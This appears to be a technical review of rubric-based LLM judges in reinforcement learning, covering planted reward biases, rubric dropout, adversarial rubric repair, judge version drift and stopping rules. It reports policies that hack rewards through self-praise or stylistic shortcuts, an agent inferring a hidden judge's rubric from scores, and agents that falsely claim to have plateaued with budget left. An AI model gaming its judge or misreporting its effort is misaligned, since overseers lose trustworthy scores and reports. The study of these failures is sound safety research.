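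A direct test would train policies on the same questions with the weights rebalanced. Mahmoud and colleagues leave this to future work, and they trained only one policy per setting. HealthBench's rubrics give 22.5% of their weight to correctness and avoidance, but HealthBench can't serve as this test because the policy never trained on those rubrics. Rebalancing also might not be enough. Gunjal and colleagues found that removing model-written fault items made no difference to a trained model's score, so such items may help only if they describe faults the policy commits.

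### Planting a bias on purpose

With an ordinary judge, nobody knows exactly which biases are present or how good the answers really are. Wang and colleagues avoid part of this problem with CHERRL, an environment in which they plant a known bias in the reward. One judge scores each answer against the rubric, and a second checks only whether the answer has a chosen feature. The reward is

$$J_{\text{biased}} = J_{\text{clean}} + \alpha\, b$$

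where *b* is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if not, and α, the size of the bonus, was 0.5 in the main experiments. The "clean" score still contains the first judge's own biases, but it leaves out the planted one.

Wang and colleagues used four features: particular words, a tone of warm good wishes, praise of the answer's own quality, and a fixed structure. For each feature, they trained a 4-billion-parameter model on HealthBench and on VerInstruct, a set of instruction-following tasks. Hacking appeared in six of the eight runs. In the other two, they suspect that the feature was so rare in ordinary answers that the policy almost never received the bonus.

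To date the onset of hacking, they tracked the average difference between the biased reward and the clean score, and the share of top-scoring answers with the planted feature. Onset is the first step at which both, after smoothing, exceed a threshold. Because any threshold is somewhat arbitrary, they tried twelve combinations and chose the step that came up most often. The average difference between the two scores is α times the share of answers that earn the bonus, so both measurements track how common the feature is. Neither requires the clean score to fall, so onset marks the spread of a shortcut, which may come before or after any loss of quality.

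The onset of hacking ranged from step 68 to step 478. To explain the variation, Wang and colleagues checked whether each feature was associated with success during the first 60 steps, before hacking began. They used an odds ratio, which divides the odds of finding the feature in a successful answer by the odds of finding it in an unsuccessful one. A ratio of 1 means the feature is unrelated to success. If 20% of successful answers and 32% of unsuccessful ones contained self-praise, the ratio would be 0.25/0.47, or 0.53.

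The table shows the six hacked runs and, for each dataset, a run without a planted bias. The task score comes from HealthBench in the first four rows and from IFBench, a test of instruction following, in the rest. The last column gives the score on Arena-Hard, the pairwise test. Before training, the model scored 42.8 on HealthBench, 31.7 on IFBench and 10.3 on Arena-Hard.

| Training data and planted bias | Onset (step) | Odds ratio | Task score | Arena-Hard |
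|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, none | – | – | 47.4 | 10.6 |
| HealthBench, tone | 68 | 1.02 | 43.2 | 10.7 |
| HealthBench, words | 91 | 0.91 | 44.4 | 10.5 |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 460 | 0.57 | 36.1 | 8.5 |
| VerInstruct, none | – | – | 33.3 | 8.5 |
| VerInstruct, words | 116 | 1.09 | 27.3 | 9.5 |
| VerInstruct, structure | 301 | 0.86 | 27.3 | 7.0 |
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 478 | 0.53 | 23.7 | 10.5 |

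Features that were more common in successful answers tended to spread sooner, probably because training reinforces everything in a successful answer, including features that didn't contribute to its success. Self-praise was more common in poor answers, so the rest of the reward worked against the bonus. The pattern has exceptions, and six runs are too few to establish a general rule, but Wang and colleagues saw the same tendency when they changed the size of the bonus.

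Once a shortcut appeared, how fast it spread depended on how easily the model could produce it. In five of the runs, the share of answers with the feature rose by at least 40 percentage points in the next 100 steps. The fixed structure spread much more slowly. When Wang and colleagues asked the model for each feature, it produced the fixed structure 66% of the time and the others at least 95% of the time.

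Self-praise took longest to appear on both datasets, yet it led to the lowest task scores, well below those of the model before training. Someone who checks a run only early on can therefore miss it.

Arena-Hard scores did not reflect much of the damage. The policy that learned self-praise on VerInstruct scored 8 points lower on IFBench than the model before training, but its Arena-Hard score rose from 10.3 to 10.5. The two HealthBench policies that learned a tone or certain words did as well on Arena-Hard as the one trained without a planted bias. Wang and colleagues suggest that Arena-Hard's judge also favours the features these policies learned, which would let hacked answers win comparisons they should lose. But the other pairwise scores did fall, to 7.0 and 8.5 in the worst cases. With a few hundred questions and scores near 10%, differences of about a point could also be due to chance.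 The result is a good reason to include a test of the task itself, but it is not enough to show that pairwise benchmarks generally miss hacking.

Wang and colleagues also built an agent that searches training logs for when hacking began, without seeing the clean score or knowing which bias they had planted. It compares answers from early and late in training, guesses at a shortcut, counts how often it occurs, and narrows down when it started. The better version of the agent gave an estimate that was off by 20 steps on average. A simpler monitor that judged each sampled step separately found no hacking in three of the six runs, probably because a style that looks normal in one answer is suspicious only when it spreads through all of them. Every run contained hacking, so the comparison doesn't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

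### Better judges and moving targets

The most obvious defence is a stronger judge. In experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues, a stronger judge kept the exploitation rate flat and at least halved the decline in overall quality. It doesn't have to be a very large model. GPT-OSS-20B agreed with the panel on 90.4% of medical items, close to the 92.1% of the larger GPT-OSS model, while the bigger Qwen3-30B-A3B agreed on only 61.9%, mostly because it gave credit too freely. It is therefore worth checking a candidate judge on a sample of answers before training. A stronger judge can still be expensive. Yang, Guo and colleagues estimate that theirs costs 20 times as much as the one they trained with, so they used it only for periodic checks.

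Their own defence, rubric dropout, leaves a random share of the rubric items out of the reward at each training step, which makes the rubric a less predictable target. At least three items always remain, and all answers to the same question are scored on the same items so their scores stay comparable. Testing uses the full rubric.

Suppose two battery reports each score 10 points above their group's average, one because of a single heavy item and the other because of ten items worth a point each. If each item has an independent 50% chance of counting, both leads average 5 points. But the first report's lead is either 10 or 0, with a standard deviation of 5, while the second's has a standard deviation of 1.6. Dropout therefore makes the reward noisier for an answer that depends on one trick than for one that is better in many ways. Yang, Guo and colleagues offer this as an intuition and don't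 claim to have shown that it explains their results.

They trained Qwen3 models of three sizes on medical and science rubrics and tested them on other benchmarks in the same fields. The table gives the stronger judge's average score late in training, between steps 400 and 600.

| Model size | Medicine, no dropout | 30% | 50% | Science, no dropout | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
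| 4 billion | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7 billion | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

In these runs, dropout never did worse than the ordinary rubric and barely changed the reward on the training task, but it only slowed the decline. For the largest model in science, the stronger judge's score fell 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 points with half the items dropped. The peak without dropout was 67.5, ten points higher than the 57.4 that the 50% dropout run averaged later on. Stopping at the peak would therefore have helped more than dropout did, but finding it would have required a stronger judge or a cheaper signal such as the self-internalization gap.

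The results also call for caution because each setting was run only once, and the best dropout rate varied with the model and the subject. In medicine, dropping 60% of the items gave a slightly lower score than dropping none. In science, every answer the largest model produced late in training without dropout also hit the length limit, so part of its collapse may be due to answers being cut off.

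Near-duplicate items weaken the method, because one copy can keep rewarding a shortcut while another is missing. If three items repeat a requirement and each has a 50% chance of being absent, all three are absent only 12.5% of the time. When Yang, Guo and colleagues grouped items with similar wording and dropped each group as a whole, the stronger judge's score improved further in both subjects and at every model size. By contrast, giving more weight to the items on which answers differ most scored 27.0% in medicine, compared with 28.2% for the ordinary rubric. These items give the clearest training signal, but they may also be the ones the policy is learning to game.

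### Attacking the rubric before training

Unlike dropout, which leaves the rubric's wording unchanged, *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) aims to find and fix gaps in the rubric before training begins. A model writes an answer meant to earn full marks while failing the task. If the usual judge gives it full marks, another judge that can't see the rubric checks whether the fault is real and serious. A repair model then revises the rubric, and the revision is kept only if the bad answer loses marks and a reviewer finds the other items intact. The cycle runs for up to seven rounds and ends early after three rounds without an accepted change.

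Yang, Zhang and colleagues tested the rubrics on pairs of answers in which one was known to be better. The repaired rubrics gave the better answer a higher score 77.1% of the time, counting ties as half. The figure was 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote directly from the request, and 74.0% for the best competing method, which came from *Chasing the Tail* and uses strong answers to refine rubrics. The number of items hardly grew, so the gain came from better items.

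Writing out the bad answer mattered. When the attacker only described possible faults, accuracy was 71.7%, perhaps because some of these faults were imaginary and the repairs then penalised good answers. When it wrote answers that met the rubric but had no deliberate fault, accuracy was 72.8%.

The repaired rubrics also led to better policies, with the best result in 13 of 15 combinations of model and measure, though some margins were small. On AlpacaEval, a 4-billion-parameter model trained with the repaired rubrics won 42.4% of length-corrected comparisons, against 42.2% for the best alternative. The experiment did not track a cheap judge and a stronger one through training to see whether their scores diverged. Yang, Zhang and colleagues rely instead on results that hold after correction for length and style, which they call indirect evidence of less reward hacking.

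*ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) measures how weak rubrics are by attacking them. Each task provides a closed set of documents and a question that calls for a firm conclusion the documents don't support. An honest answer has to explain this lack of support. A model writes a rubric for the task, an attacker who can read the rubric writes an answer to beat it, and a judge scores both the attacker's answer and an honest one. Another model, called the oracle, checks the attacker's answer against a certificate that lists what the evidence does and doesn't permit. The rubric counts as exploited if the attacker's answer violates the certificate and scores at least as high as the honest answer.

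One task was to give the exact probability that a drug prevents COVID-19, but the documents included no prevention trials. The model-written rubric gave full credit for answering 0.0%, which confuses missing evidence with evidence of no effect. The attacker's confident answer scored 100 out of 100, and the honest answer scored 36.

On the main set of 150 tasks, attackers exploited between 8% and 26% of the rubrics, depending on which of eleven models had written them. On 45 especially difficult tasks, the range was 36% to 98%. Qin and colleagues selected these tasks because at least two of three reference models had failed on them, so the higher rates don't describe ordinary use. Attackers exploited none of the rubrics that followed the certificates on these 45 tasks. This shows good rubrics are possible for these tasks, but their writers had information that an ordinary rubric writer doesn't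 get.

Asking for a careful rubric helped somewhat. When the model was instructed to reward faithful use of the evidence, the rate on the difficult tasks fell from 36% to 22% for Claude Opus 5, from 42% to 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 67% to 49% for Claude Sonnet 5. Only the drop for Claude Sonnet 5 was statistically significant, and only before correction for testing three models. A second draft may also do better or worse than the first. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote six rubrics for each of the 45 difficult tasks, and on 27 of them some rubrics were exploited and others weren't.

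The measured rates also depend heavily on the model that checks the attacks, called the oracle. Qin and colleagues kept 45 rubrics, the attacks on them and the judge's scores the same, and changed only the oracle. The exploitation rate was 33.3% with Claude Opus 5, 66.7% with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 75.6% with GPT-5.6 Sol. They couldn't establish which oracle was most accurate, partly because an audit found faults in some of the honest answers used for comparison. The same uncertainty affects repair by attack, where a model decides which faults are real. A lenient checker would leave gaps in the rubric, and an overly strict one could add items that penalise sound work.

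## How standards shift over time

If someone repairs a rubric between training runs, a score of 0.8 may not mean the same thing before and after the repair. The meaning of an output's score can also shift if the judge changes, if the users whose standards the judge applies change those standards, or if the outputs it is compared against change. If the battery manufacturer's reports scored 70 in March and 78 in September, the reports may have improved, or the judge may have become more lenient.

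### The judge changes

Human markers grow stricter or laxer over time, usually by small amounts. Measurement Incorporated's *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* (2019) describes markers of a school test used in several US states between 2016 and 2018. They were fairly stable in mathematics and became slightly stricter on short English answers. On essays they became slightly stricter or moderately more lenient, depending on which quality they were marking. Together, these shifts changed pupils' results by less than one point on scales 432 to 582 points wide. Hoskens and Wilson's *Real-time feedback on rater drift in constructed-response items* (2001), an older study of essay marking, reports that markers drifted towards the mean over five successive periods.

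Replacing a model judge can have a much larger effect. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had successive versions of several models score the same 977 Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's school-leaving exam, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. A positive number in the table means the newer judge was more lenient.

| Change of judge | Average shift in points |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
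| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

A school that switched its marking from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 between two year groups would see writing appear to decline by about three quarters of a standard deviation of the human scores. Checking correlation with human scores wouldn't have revealed the change, since the correlation was 0.51 for the older version and 0.53 for the newer one. The figure of less than one point for human markers isn't quite comparable, because it adds up opposite shifts across many markers and questions.

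A judge's average score can also hide worse problems in how it scores individual pieces of work. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, compared old and new versions of three open models on 348 machine-learning research proposals and found a different problem with each new version. Qwen 3.6 was mainly more lenient than Qwen 3.5, by about a third of a standard deviation. Gemma 4 was on average only 0.11 standard deviations stricter than Gemma 3, which could be chance, but it scored weak proposals 0.80 lower and strong ones 0.43 higher. Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score, even though it wrote specific comments on each one.

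Anyone using these judges to pick the best 30% of proposals would have seen the new versions change 37% of the selection with Qwen, 39% with Gemma and 59% with Mistral. Part of that change is noise, since a judge also changes its picks when it scores the same proposals twice. The new versions account for 12, 35 and 14 percentage points of the change, respectively.

### Users change their minds

A user's standard can change within an hour. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine practitioners with experience building products on language models use a tool called EvalGen. The tool suggests criteria, asks the user to mark outputs as good or bad, and keeps the automatic checks that agree best with those marks. The practitioners had up to 40 minutes to write checks for a model that picked out well-known people, companies and other entities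 from 100 tweets.

The nine participants in a study by Shankar and colleagues needed criteria to grade outputs, but they learned what their criteria were only by grading. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift. Five participants wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of fault, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them first rejected any output with an entity that wasn't a proper noun, but after seeing how much the outputs varied, they wanted to require only that most entities be proper nouns. One participant twice marked an output as bad just to stay consistent with earlier grades.

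Someone who adds a criterion after seeing a new fault has learned something about the task. Relaxing "all" to "most" may correct a rule that was too strict, or it may just lower the standard to what the model can do, and the grades alone aren't enough to tell which. A manufacturer that has read ten battery reports with vague forecasts could come to accept vague forecasts without deciding to.

The study was small and short, and nearly everyone worked on the same task, so it can't show whether standards settle with more practice. Shankar and colleagues doubt that they would, because participants were adapting their criteria to the outputs they saw, and a new model would produce different ones. They suggest going back to regrade earlier outputs when the criteria change, as teachers do with earlier papers when they adjust a marking scheme partway through.

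### The rubric is revised

Some training methods change the rubric on purpose. *EvoRubrics* (2026) trains a rubric generator alongside the policy so that the criteria become finer as the policy improves. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) also updates both, on the grounds that a fixed rubric can't adapt to changes in what the policy writes.

Adding items to a rubric keeps the standard demanding, but the scores no longer show progress. Suppose an early battery report earns 8 of 10 points, for a score of 0.8. Someone then adds items worth another 10 points, on subsidies and the range of possible outcomes. A later report earns all 10 of the original points and 6 of the new ones. Its score is 16 out of 20, or 0.8 again, though it would have scored 1.0 on the original rubric. Conversely, Chen and colleagues warn that a rising score under changing rubrics may reflect a change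 in the standard rather than in the model's ability.

Tightening a standard, unlike letting it drift, is a deliberate change that someone can describe and give a reason for. The reason needs checking, because a revised rubric can be harder without being better. *SkillCoach* (2026), which evaluates how agents use written skills, compared its first and revised rubrics on the same 50 test cases. The revised rubrics covered 83.7% of the key points in a human reference, up from 71.6%. This is decent evidence that the revision made the rubrics more complete, though a model did the comparing and coverage doesn't measure whether the weights are right.

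A rubric revision is easier to follow if it leaves the old items unchanged. In *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) let a model add dimensions to their test of emotional support but not reword existing ones. They then rescored old conversations with the enlarged rubric. On the original rubric, GPT-5 had scored 2.44 points below GPT-4.1, out of ten, at withholding advice when appropriate. On the enlarged rubric the gap was 2.53 points, so the finding didn't depend on the version used.

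*MetaRubric* (2026) allows rewording, but its instructions forbid adding a requirement, weakening one, or changing a weight. Even rewording can change scores. If the manufacturer clarifies that "main competitors" means the three largest, a report that names only two may lose a point that a generous judge used to give it.

### The rivals change

A rating can fall even when the work hasn't changed. Suppose battery report A beats report B in 64% of comparisons, which puts it 100 Elo points ahead. If the scale sets the average rating at 1500, A has 1550 and B has 1450. A new report C then beats A 76% of the time, a lead of 200 points. To keep the average at 1500, the ratings become 1667 for C, 1467 for A and 1367 for B. Report A has lost 83 points, and its average win rate has dropped from 64% to 44%. If B had been an anchor with its rating fixed at 1450, A would have stayed at 1550 and C would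 have entered at 1750.

Chess players have argued about this problem for decades. When two players' ratings adjust at the same rate, the winner gains exactly as many points as the loser drops, so the total changes only when players join or leave. If a junior starts at 1200, improves, and retires at 1500, the remaining players have 300 fewer points between them, even if they play as well as ever, which is called rating deflation. Inflation occurs when a player starts at 1500 and retires at 1200, leaving the others with 300 extra points.

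Far more players have ratings above 2700 today than in the 1980s, and people disagree about whether this reflects inflation or better chess. In 2011 Kenneth Regan and Guy Haworth used chess programs to grade players' moves, a standard that doesn't depend on the pool of players, and found little or no inflation. In 2024 the international chess federation decided that lower ratings had deflated, and raised each rating between 1000 and 2000 by 40% of its distance from 2000, so 1500 became 1700. These conclusions could both be right, since different parts of a rating pool can drift in different directions.

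Leaderboards for AI systems that recalculate all ratings together don't lose points through retirement, but they still need an anchor to fix the scale.

### Pinning the judge and keeping anchors

The easiest precaution is to pin the judge by requesting a specific dated version instead of a name that always points to the latest one, and to record that version, the prompt and the rubric with every score. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) told the same model to score more strictly, and its average scores for summaries fell by up to 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1. Rewording the prompt for Mistral Small 3.2 restored part of the spread in its scores.

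Pinning a judge to one version has limits. Providers withdraw old versions: Claude Sonnet 4 became unavailable between the Portuguese and English parts of Sunkavalli's study. Zhang and Yang caution that a pinned version behind a provider's interface doesn't guarantee unchanged weights. And a judge that never changes keeps its faults, which a policy can continue to exploit.

Anchors, which are old reports that the judge rescores in every round, can reveal a change that the version number doesn't show. The manufacturer could keep 20 of them, ranging from poor to excellent. Because the reports stay the same, any change in their scores beyond noise must come from the judge or its instructions. In Sunkavalli's data, scoring 20 essays with both versions was enough to detect four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time. Detecting the fifth, a 19-point shift between Opus versions, required about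 100 essays.

Li used anchors with human labels to monitor a product continuously, so that a team would not blame the product when a change in the judge lowered the average score. In simulated runs, a real change of Gemini version raised scores by at most 0.07. With 200 anchors and one rescored for every five ordinary items, the method detected the change in all 60 runs on chatbot answers and in 50 of 60 on summaries. With 50 anchors and one rescored for every 20 ordinary items, it detected the change in only 4 of 60 runs on each. Even with the larger set, detection typically took about 500 items.

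Checking so often requires a statistical test designed for it. When Li reran an ordinary test after every new anchor score, it raised a false alarm in 75% of the runs on chatbot answers in which nothing had changed.

Anchors can't show that users now want something different, since the human labels are as old as the anchors. If the judge and the product change at about the same time, Li's method attributes the alarm to the judge and may miss a real decline in the product. The anchors may also differ from current work. GPT-5.5 was 0.45 standard deviations stricter than GPT-5.4 on Zhang and Yang's anchors, but 0.73 stricter on their wider pool.

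### Rescoring old work

When the judge changes, the most direct remedy is to have the new judge rescore old work. Rescoring everything gives a clean comparison, but it means repeating all past scoring each time the judge changes. Most people will rescore only a sample, and how they choose it affects the comparison.

*Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift* (Donoghue and Sgammato, 2025) shows that choosing a sample by its old scores can make a judge seem to drift. In an extreme case, a judge gives each report a 1 or a 2 almost at random. Someone picks 90 reports that got a 2 and 10 that got a 1, for an average of 1.9. When the same judge scores them again, about half get each grade and the average falls to 1.5. The judge seems to have become much stricter, though it hasn't changed. This mistake is easy to make with AI work because people tend to keep their best old reports and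 delete the rest. If the old judge is still available, it should score the sample again, so that the new judge's scores can be compared with that second set.

The measure of change matters as well. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) proposes scoring a fixed set of responses throughout training and computing

$$\text{drift} = 1 - \text{corr}(s_t, s_0)$$

where *s*₀ are the scores at the start and *s*ₜ the scores at step *t*. Nobody has tested it yet, and it has an obvious gap. If a judge takes 10 points off every response, the correlation is still 1 and the measured drift is zero. The average difference should be reported beside it.

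### Linking two versions

A link converts scores from one version of a rubric to the scale of another, using work scored with both. For example, if the manufacturer tightens its rubric, the same judge could score five old reports with each version.

| Report | Old rubric | New rubric |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 36 |
| 2 | 60 | 50 |
| 3 | 70 | 52 |
| 4 | 80 | 64 |
| 5 | 90 | 68 |

The average falls from 70 to 54, and the standard deviation of the new scores is 0.8 times that of the old ones. A simple linear link matches both:

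$$\text{new} = 54 + 0.8\,(\text{old} - 70)$$

Last spring another report scored 80 on the old rubric, and today's report scores 70 on the new one. The link converts the old 80 to 62, so today's report is about 8 points better on the new scale, even though its raw score is lower. For the five reports themselves, the link is off by 2 to 4 points, so a gain of 8 is probably real, but a gain of 3 would not be convincing.

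The link needs only ten judgments, but it gives the same converted score to any two reports that had the same old score. If both got 80 and only one discussed subsidies, their scores on the new rubric will differ, but the formula gives both of them 62. It is also unreliable above 90, where there is no data and the best new work is likely to fall. For a few important reports, rescoring is better than linking.

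Linking corrects average scores much better than individual ones. When Sunkavalli adjusted judges' scores to match human scores on 100 essays, the typical error on other essays fell only from 191 points to 160 with a constant correction and to 154 with a linear one. Yet linking with 100 anchors removed nearly all of the false 133-point decline between Sonnet versions. In Zhang and Yang's data, even a linear link fitted to the whole pool of proposals explained less than 8% of the variation in how individual proposals' scores changed, for both Qwen and Gemma.

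Zhang and Yang therefore recommend about 200 trial judgments on anchors before a new judge goes into use. They advise rejecting a judge that gives most work the same score. If the new judge changes the rankings more than repeat runs do, they advise rescoring old work or keeping the old judge, and relying on a link only if the scale has merely moved. The cut-offs are provisional because Zhang and Yang set them after seeing much of their data. They describe Qwen as mainly a shift in leniency, but its rankings on the full pool also changed more than repeat runs did, so a strict reading would require rescoring there too.

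### One test that stays put

Anchors and links track the scale, but someone training a policy also needs to know whether its work is improving. The policy's latest work should be scored on a fixed test that is kept out of training. *EvoRubric* (2026), a different paper from *EvoRubrics*, keeps its original rubric and grader fixed during training while new criteria evolve. Scores on the original items are therefore comparable from step to step, but the policy also trains on those items, so a rise in these scores is weaker evidence of improvement than a rise on an outside test.

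A fixed test requires a full round of judging each time and can't measure improvements that its designers didn't anticipate. As the work improves, scores also approach the maximum, leaving little room to show further gains. Before retiring the test, the user can link it to its replacement by scoring the same work on both for one round.

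## Combining the methods and deciding when to stop

Pass marks, rubrics and comparisons have different weaknesses, so the battery manufacturer can combine them in one success criterion. The criterion would include a few hard minimums, a short graded rubric, a comparison of each draft with the best one so far, a second judge whose verdicts the agent never sees, and a budget.

### Building the criterion

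A hard minimum is a requirement that a report must meet to be usable, however good the rest is. The manufacturer might require that every cited source exists, every quotation appears in its source, and the market figures are for Germany. The agent then can't offset an invented source with a good forecast.

A minimum works only if the grader checks it. In *Outcomes*, Nowicki and Bhat (2026) warn that graders tend to approve everything unless the rubric demands evidence. A grader asked only whether a brief covers a topic can pass it after finding a paragraph on that topic, without opening any sources. Nowicki and Bhat advise asking for something specific, such as a dollar figure or the quoted words on the cited page. Their own rubric also rules out copies of a page on other websites, so that a scraped copy can't be accepted in place of a dead link.

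Each minimum may also cause the grader to reject good work. If there are five minimums and the grader wrongly fails a good draft on each 5% of the time, it rejects about 23% of good drafts. The manufacturer should therefore keep the list short and use a program for any check it can do, such as whether a link opens.

Drafts that pass the minimums get a rubric score, which rewards the agent for exceeding them. The judge adds up the points and divides by 10.

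| Rubric item | Points |
|---|---|
| Takes the market's size from a primary source | +5 |
| States the forecast's assumptions and gives a range | +3 |
| Gives the three largest competitors' shares | +2 |
| Makes a recommendation that doesn't follow from the figures | −3 |
| Includes material that doesn't bear on the decision | −2 |

The last item is there because rubrics mostly reward including things, and Mahmoud and colleagues' medical model responded to this by giving longer, less accurate answers. Some evidence also supports keeping the scoring method simple. RAND's *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* compared five methods for model graders on four expert-graded benchmarks and favoured a single rubric over more elaborate methods, such as breaking the criteria down.

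Next, a judge compares each new draft with the best one so far, and the new draft replaces it only if it wins in both orders of presentation. The comparison covers improvements that the rubric leaves out, and can catch a draft that has gained rubric points but become worse to read. If the rubric and the comparison disagree, the manufacturer should keep the old draft and read both drafts, since either the rubric is missing something or the judge is biased.

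A separate model should do all this judging, as in Anthropic's loops. Melnyk and Dai (2026) set the same rule in *Driving the Agent Quality Flywheel from Your Coding Agent*, a guide for Google's developers, and recommend trusting the differences between runs more than any single score. That suits this criterion, which depends more on whether a draft is better than the last one than on whether it deserves a score of 0.78. A few anchors would show whether the judge has changed between rounds.

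Finally, the budget limits the number of rounds and the money spent, so a judge that always finds something to criticise can't keep the loop running indefinitely. Nowicki and Bhat point out that if every run reaches the limit with the same kind of complaint, the writer can't act on the feedback, and further rounds waste money.

### Why the minimums stay out of the score

The manufacturer could instead treat an invented source as one more rubric item, with a penalty of 4 points. A draft that earns all 10 positive points but contains an invented source would then score 0.6. A draft with no invented sources that takes the market's size from a primary source but misses the other two positive items would score 0.5, so the draft with the invented source would rank higher.

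A larger penalty would fix this example. Honest drafts can score anywhere from −0.5 to 1, so a penalty of more than 15 points would always put the dishonest draft last. But a penalty that large works as a pass/fail test, and rejecting the draft outright is clearer.

Averaging can also reward a draft for inventing a source. Suppose an honest draft would earn 8 out of 10 points, and inventing a source for the competitors' shares would earn the other 2. If the judge deducts 4 points for an invented source, inventing one raises the expected score when the judge catches it less than half the time. If the judge instead gives the whole draft zero, inventing one raises the expected score only when the judge catches it less than 20% of the time. Rejection is the stronger deterrent, but it still depends on the judge catching invented sources often enough.

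In a revision loop, a rejected draft should go back to the agent with the reason, so that the agent knows what to fix. Training needs more care, because if every attempt in a group fails a minimum requirement, the group provides no signal.

### A judge the agent never sees

The second judge should be a model from a different company and compare drafts without the rubric. Every two or three rounds, it compares the current best draft with the best draft from the previous check. If the rubric score has risen but the second judge no longer prefers the newer draft, the agent may be raising its score without improving the report, as happened in the reward-hacking experiments.

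An agent can work out a hidden rubric from the scores, so hiding the second judge's instructions isn't enough. *Inverse Rubric Optimization* (Girit, Shor and colleagues, 2026) introduces a task for studying this. An agent writes a prompt, a smaller model uses it to write poems, and a judge scores the poems against a rubric that the agent can't read. The agent has a fixed number of labels, and each score uses one. It can test prompts until the labels run out, then submits a final prompt, which is scored on new topics.

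They used five rubrics, each based on the style of different poets and each with partial credit, so that a partly correct guess would still move the score. Because some judges were harsher than others, they normalised the average score *S*:

$$\hat{S} = \frac{S - S_{\text{blind}}}{S_{\text{rubric}} - S_{\text{blind}}}$$

Here *S*_blind is the average score without any guidance and *S*_rubric is the average when the rubric is visible. A result of 0 means the agent has learned nothing useful, and 1 means its prompt works as well as seeing the rubric.

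In one run, Claude Fable 5 could use up to 1,000 labels to learn the preferences of a judge based on Milton, the hardest of the five judges. It tried several styles of poetry, looked for features that high-scoring poems shared, and removed features to see whether the score dropped. Its first batch of poems averaged 3.3, and its final prompt scored 6.19 on new topics, which closed 91% of the gap to the score achieved with the rubric visible. The batches add up to 478 labels, less than half the number available.

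After a few hundred scores, then, the rubric was no longer effectively hidden. Five rounds of work on a battery report would reveal much less, but an agent that runs overnight could collect hundreds of scores. The second judge's verdicts should therefore go only to the manufacturer. They can still influence the work a little, since the manufacturer may use them to choose between drafts. *VeRO* (Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues, 2026) includes a similar separation. Its coding agents improve other agents' programs with a fixed number of evaluations and no access to the test data.

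### Agents that stop with budget left

Girit and colleagues also found that agents didn't make full use of their labels. With a larger budget, they used more labels but a smaller share of those available. Fable 5 did better than the other models on small budgets but didn't improve on the largest.

In follow-up experiments, mostly with Claude Opus 4.6 as the agent, the same researchers tried to change this. One change that worked was telling the agent that the judge's preferences were learnable, that a near-perfect score of around 9 was possible, and that a score of 4 was far from the best. When GPT-5.5 received this message, its normalised score with 1,000 labels rose from 0.13 to 0.41. The researchers usually combined the message with general advice on searching, such as running controlled comparisons. This led the agents to think more per label, but not to use more labels.

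The other successful change was to clear the agent's context. In one version, each time an agent submitted a prompt, the researchers replaced the agent with a fresh one that had the saved prompt, a summary and all the earlier results. In another, they compressed the agent's history every 40,000 tokens. The message and the fresh starts together roughly doubled the score at every budget.

Demanding more effort didn't work nearly as well. When the researchers told agents after each submission to work harder, agents in 13 of 15 runs claimed they had plateaued or run out of ideas. On average, these runs had more than half of their 10,000 labels left. When the researchers required agents to use 95% of their labels before the final evaluation, the agents used the remainder on large, pointless retests of prompts they already had.

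The scores measure only how well the agents satisfied one model judge, so the doubling doesn't show that the poems got better. The researchers could also base their encouraging message on knowing that high scores were possible, but the manufacturer doesn't know that about a report nobody has written yet. Still, the results are a good reason not to believe an agent that says its work can't be improved. The manufacturer can give a fresh agent the best draft and a summary of what has been tried, and should use the measured gains to decide when to stop.

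### A stopping rule

Let *g* be the expected gain in rubric score from the next round, *c* the cost of that round, and *v* the value of raising the score from 0 to 1. Another round is worth its cost if *vg* is greater than *c*, or equivalently, *g* is greater than *c*/*v*.

The gain should also be larger than the judge's error ε, which is the typical error in the measured difference between two drafts. Otherwise the manufacturer can't tell whether the round helped. The agent should continue only while both conditions hold:

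$$g > \max\left(\varepsilon,\; \frac{c}{v}\right)$$

Suppose ε is 0.03, a full point is worth €2,000, and each round costs €30, including the time to read the draft. The cost condition then requires a gain of at least 0.015 points. The table shows three successive revisions. The third column assumes that the judge's error is normally distributed and that nothing else is known about the drafts.

| Revision | Measured gain | Chance that the new draft is better | Value of the gain |
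|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 95% | €100 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 75% | €40 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 63% | €20 |

A simple forecast is that the next gain will be about as large as the last one. After the first revision the forecast is 0.05, which is above 0.03, so the agent continues. After the second it is 0.02, so the agent stops before the third revision, which would have cost €30 and added €20 of value. Comparing the forecast only with cost would have allowed the third revision, because a gain of 0.02 is worth more than €30.

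If anything, the forecast is too high. The second gain was 40% of the first, and if later gains keep shrinking at that rate, all the remaining rounds together will add only about 0.013. The second revision is still more likely than not to be an improvement, and whether to keep it depends on how it compares with the best draft.

One disappointing round can be bad luck. If a revision really improves the report by 0.05, the judge will still measure a gain of 0.02 or less about 16% of the time. A more cautious rule is to stop only after two small gains in a row, which in this example means making the third revision as well. The Milton run shows how misleading individual scores can be. The 19th batch of poems averaged 6.53, and no batch beat it until the 33rd, at 6.67. Both figures were higher than the 6.19 that the final prompt scored on new topics, so luck probably raised them both.

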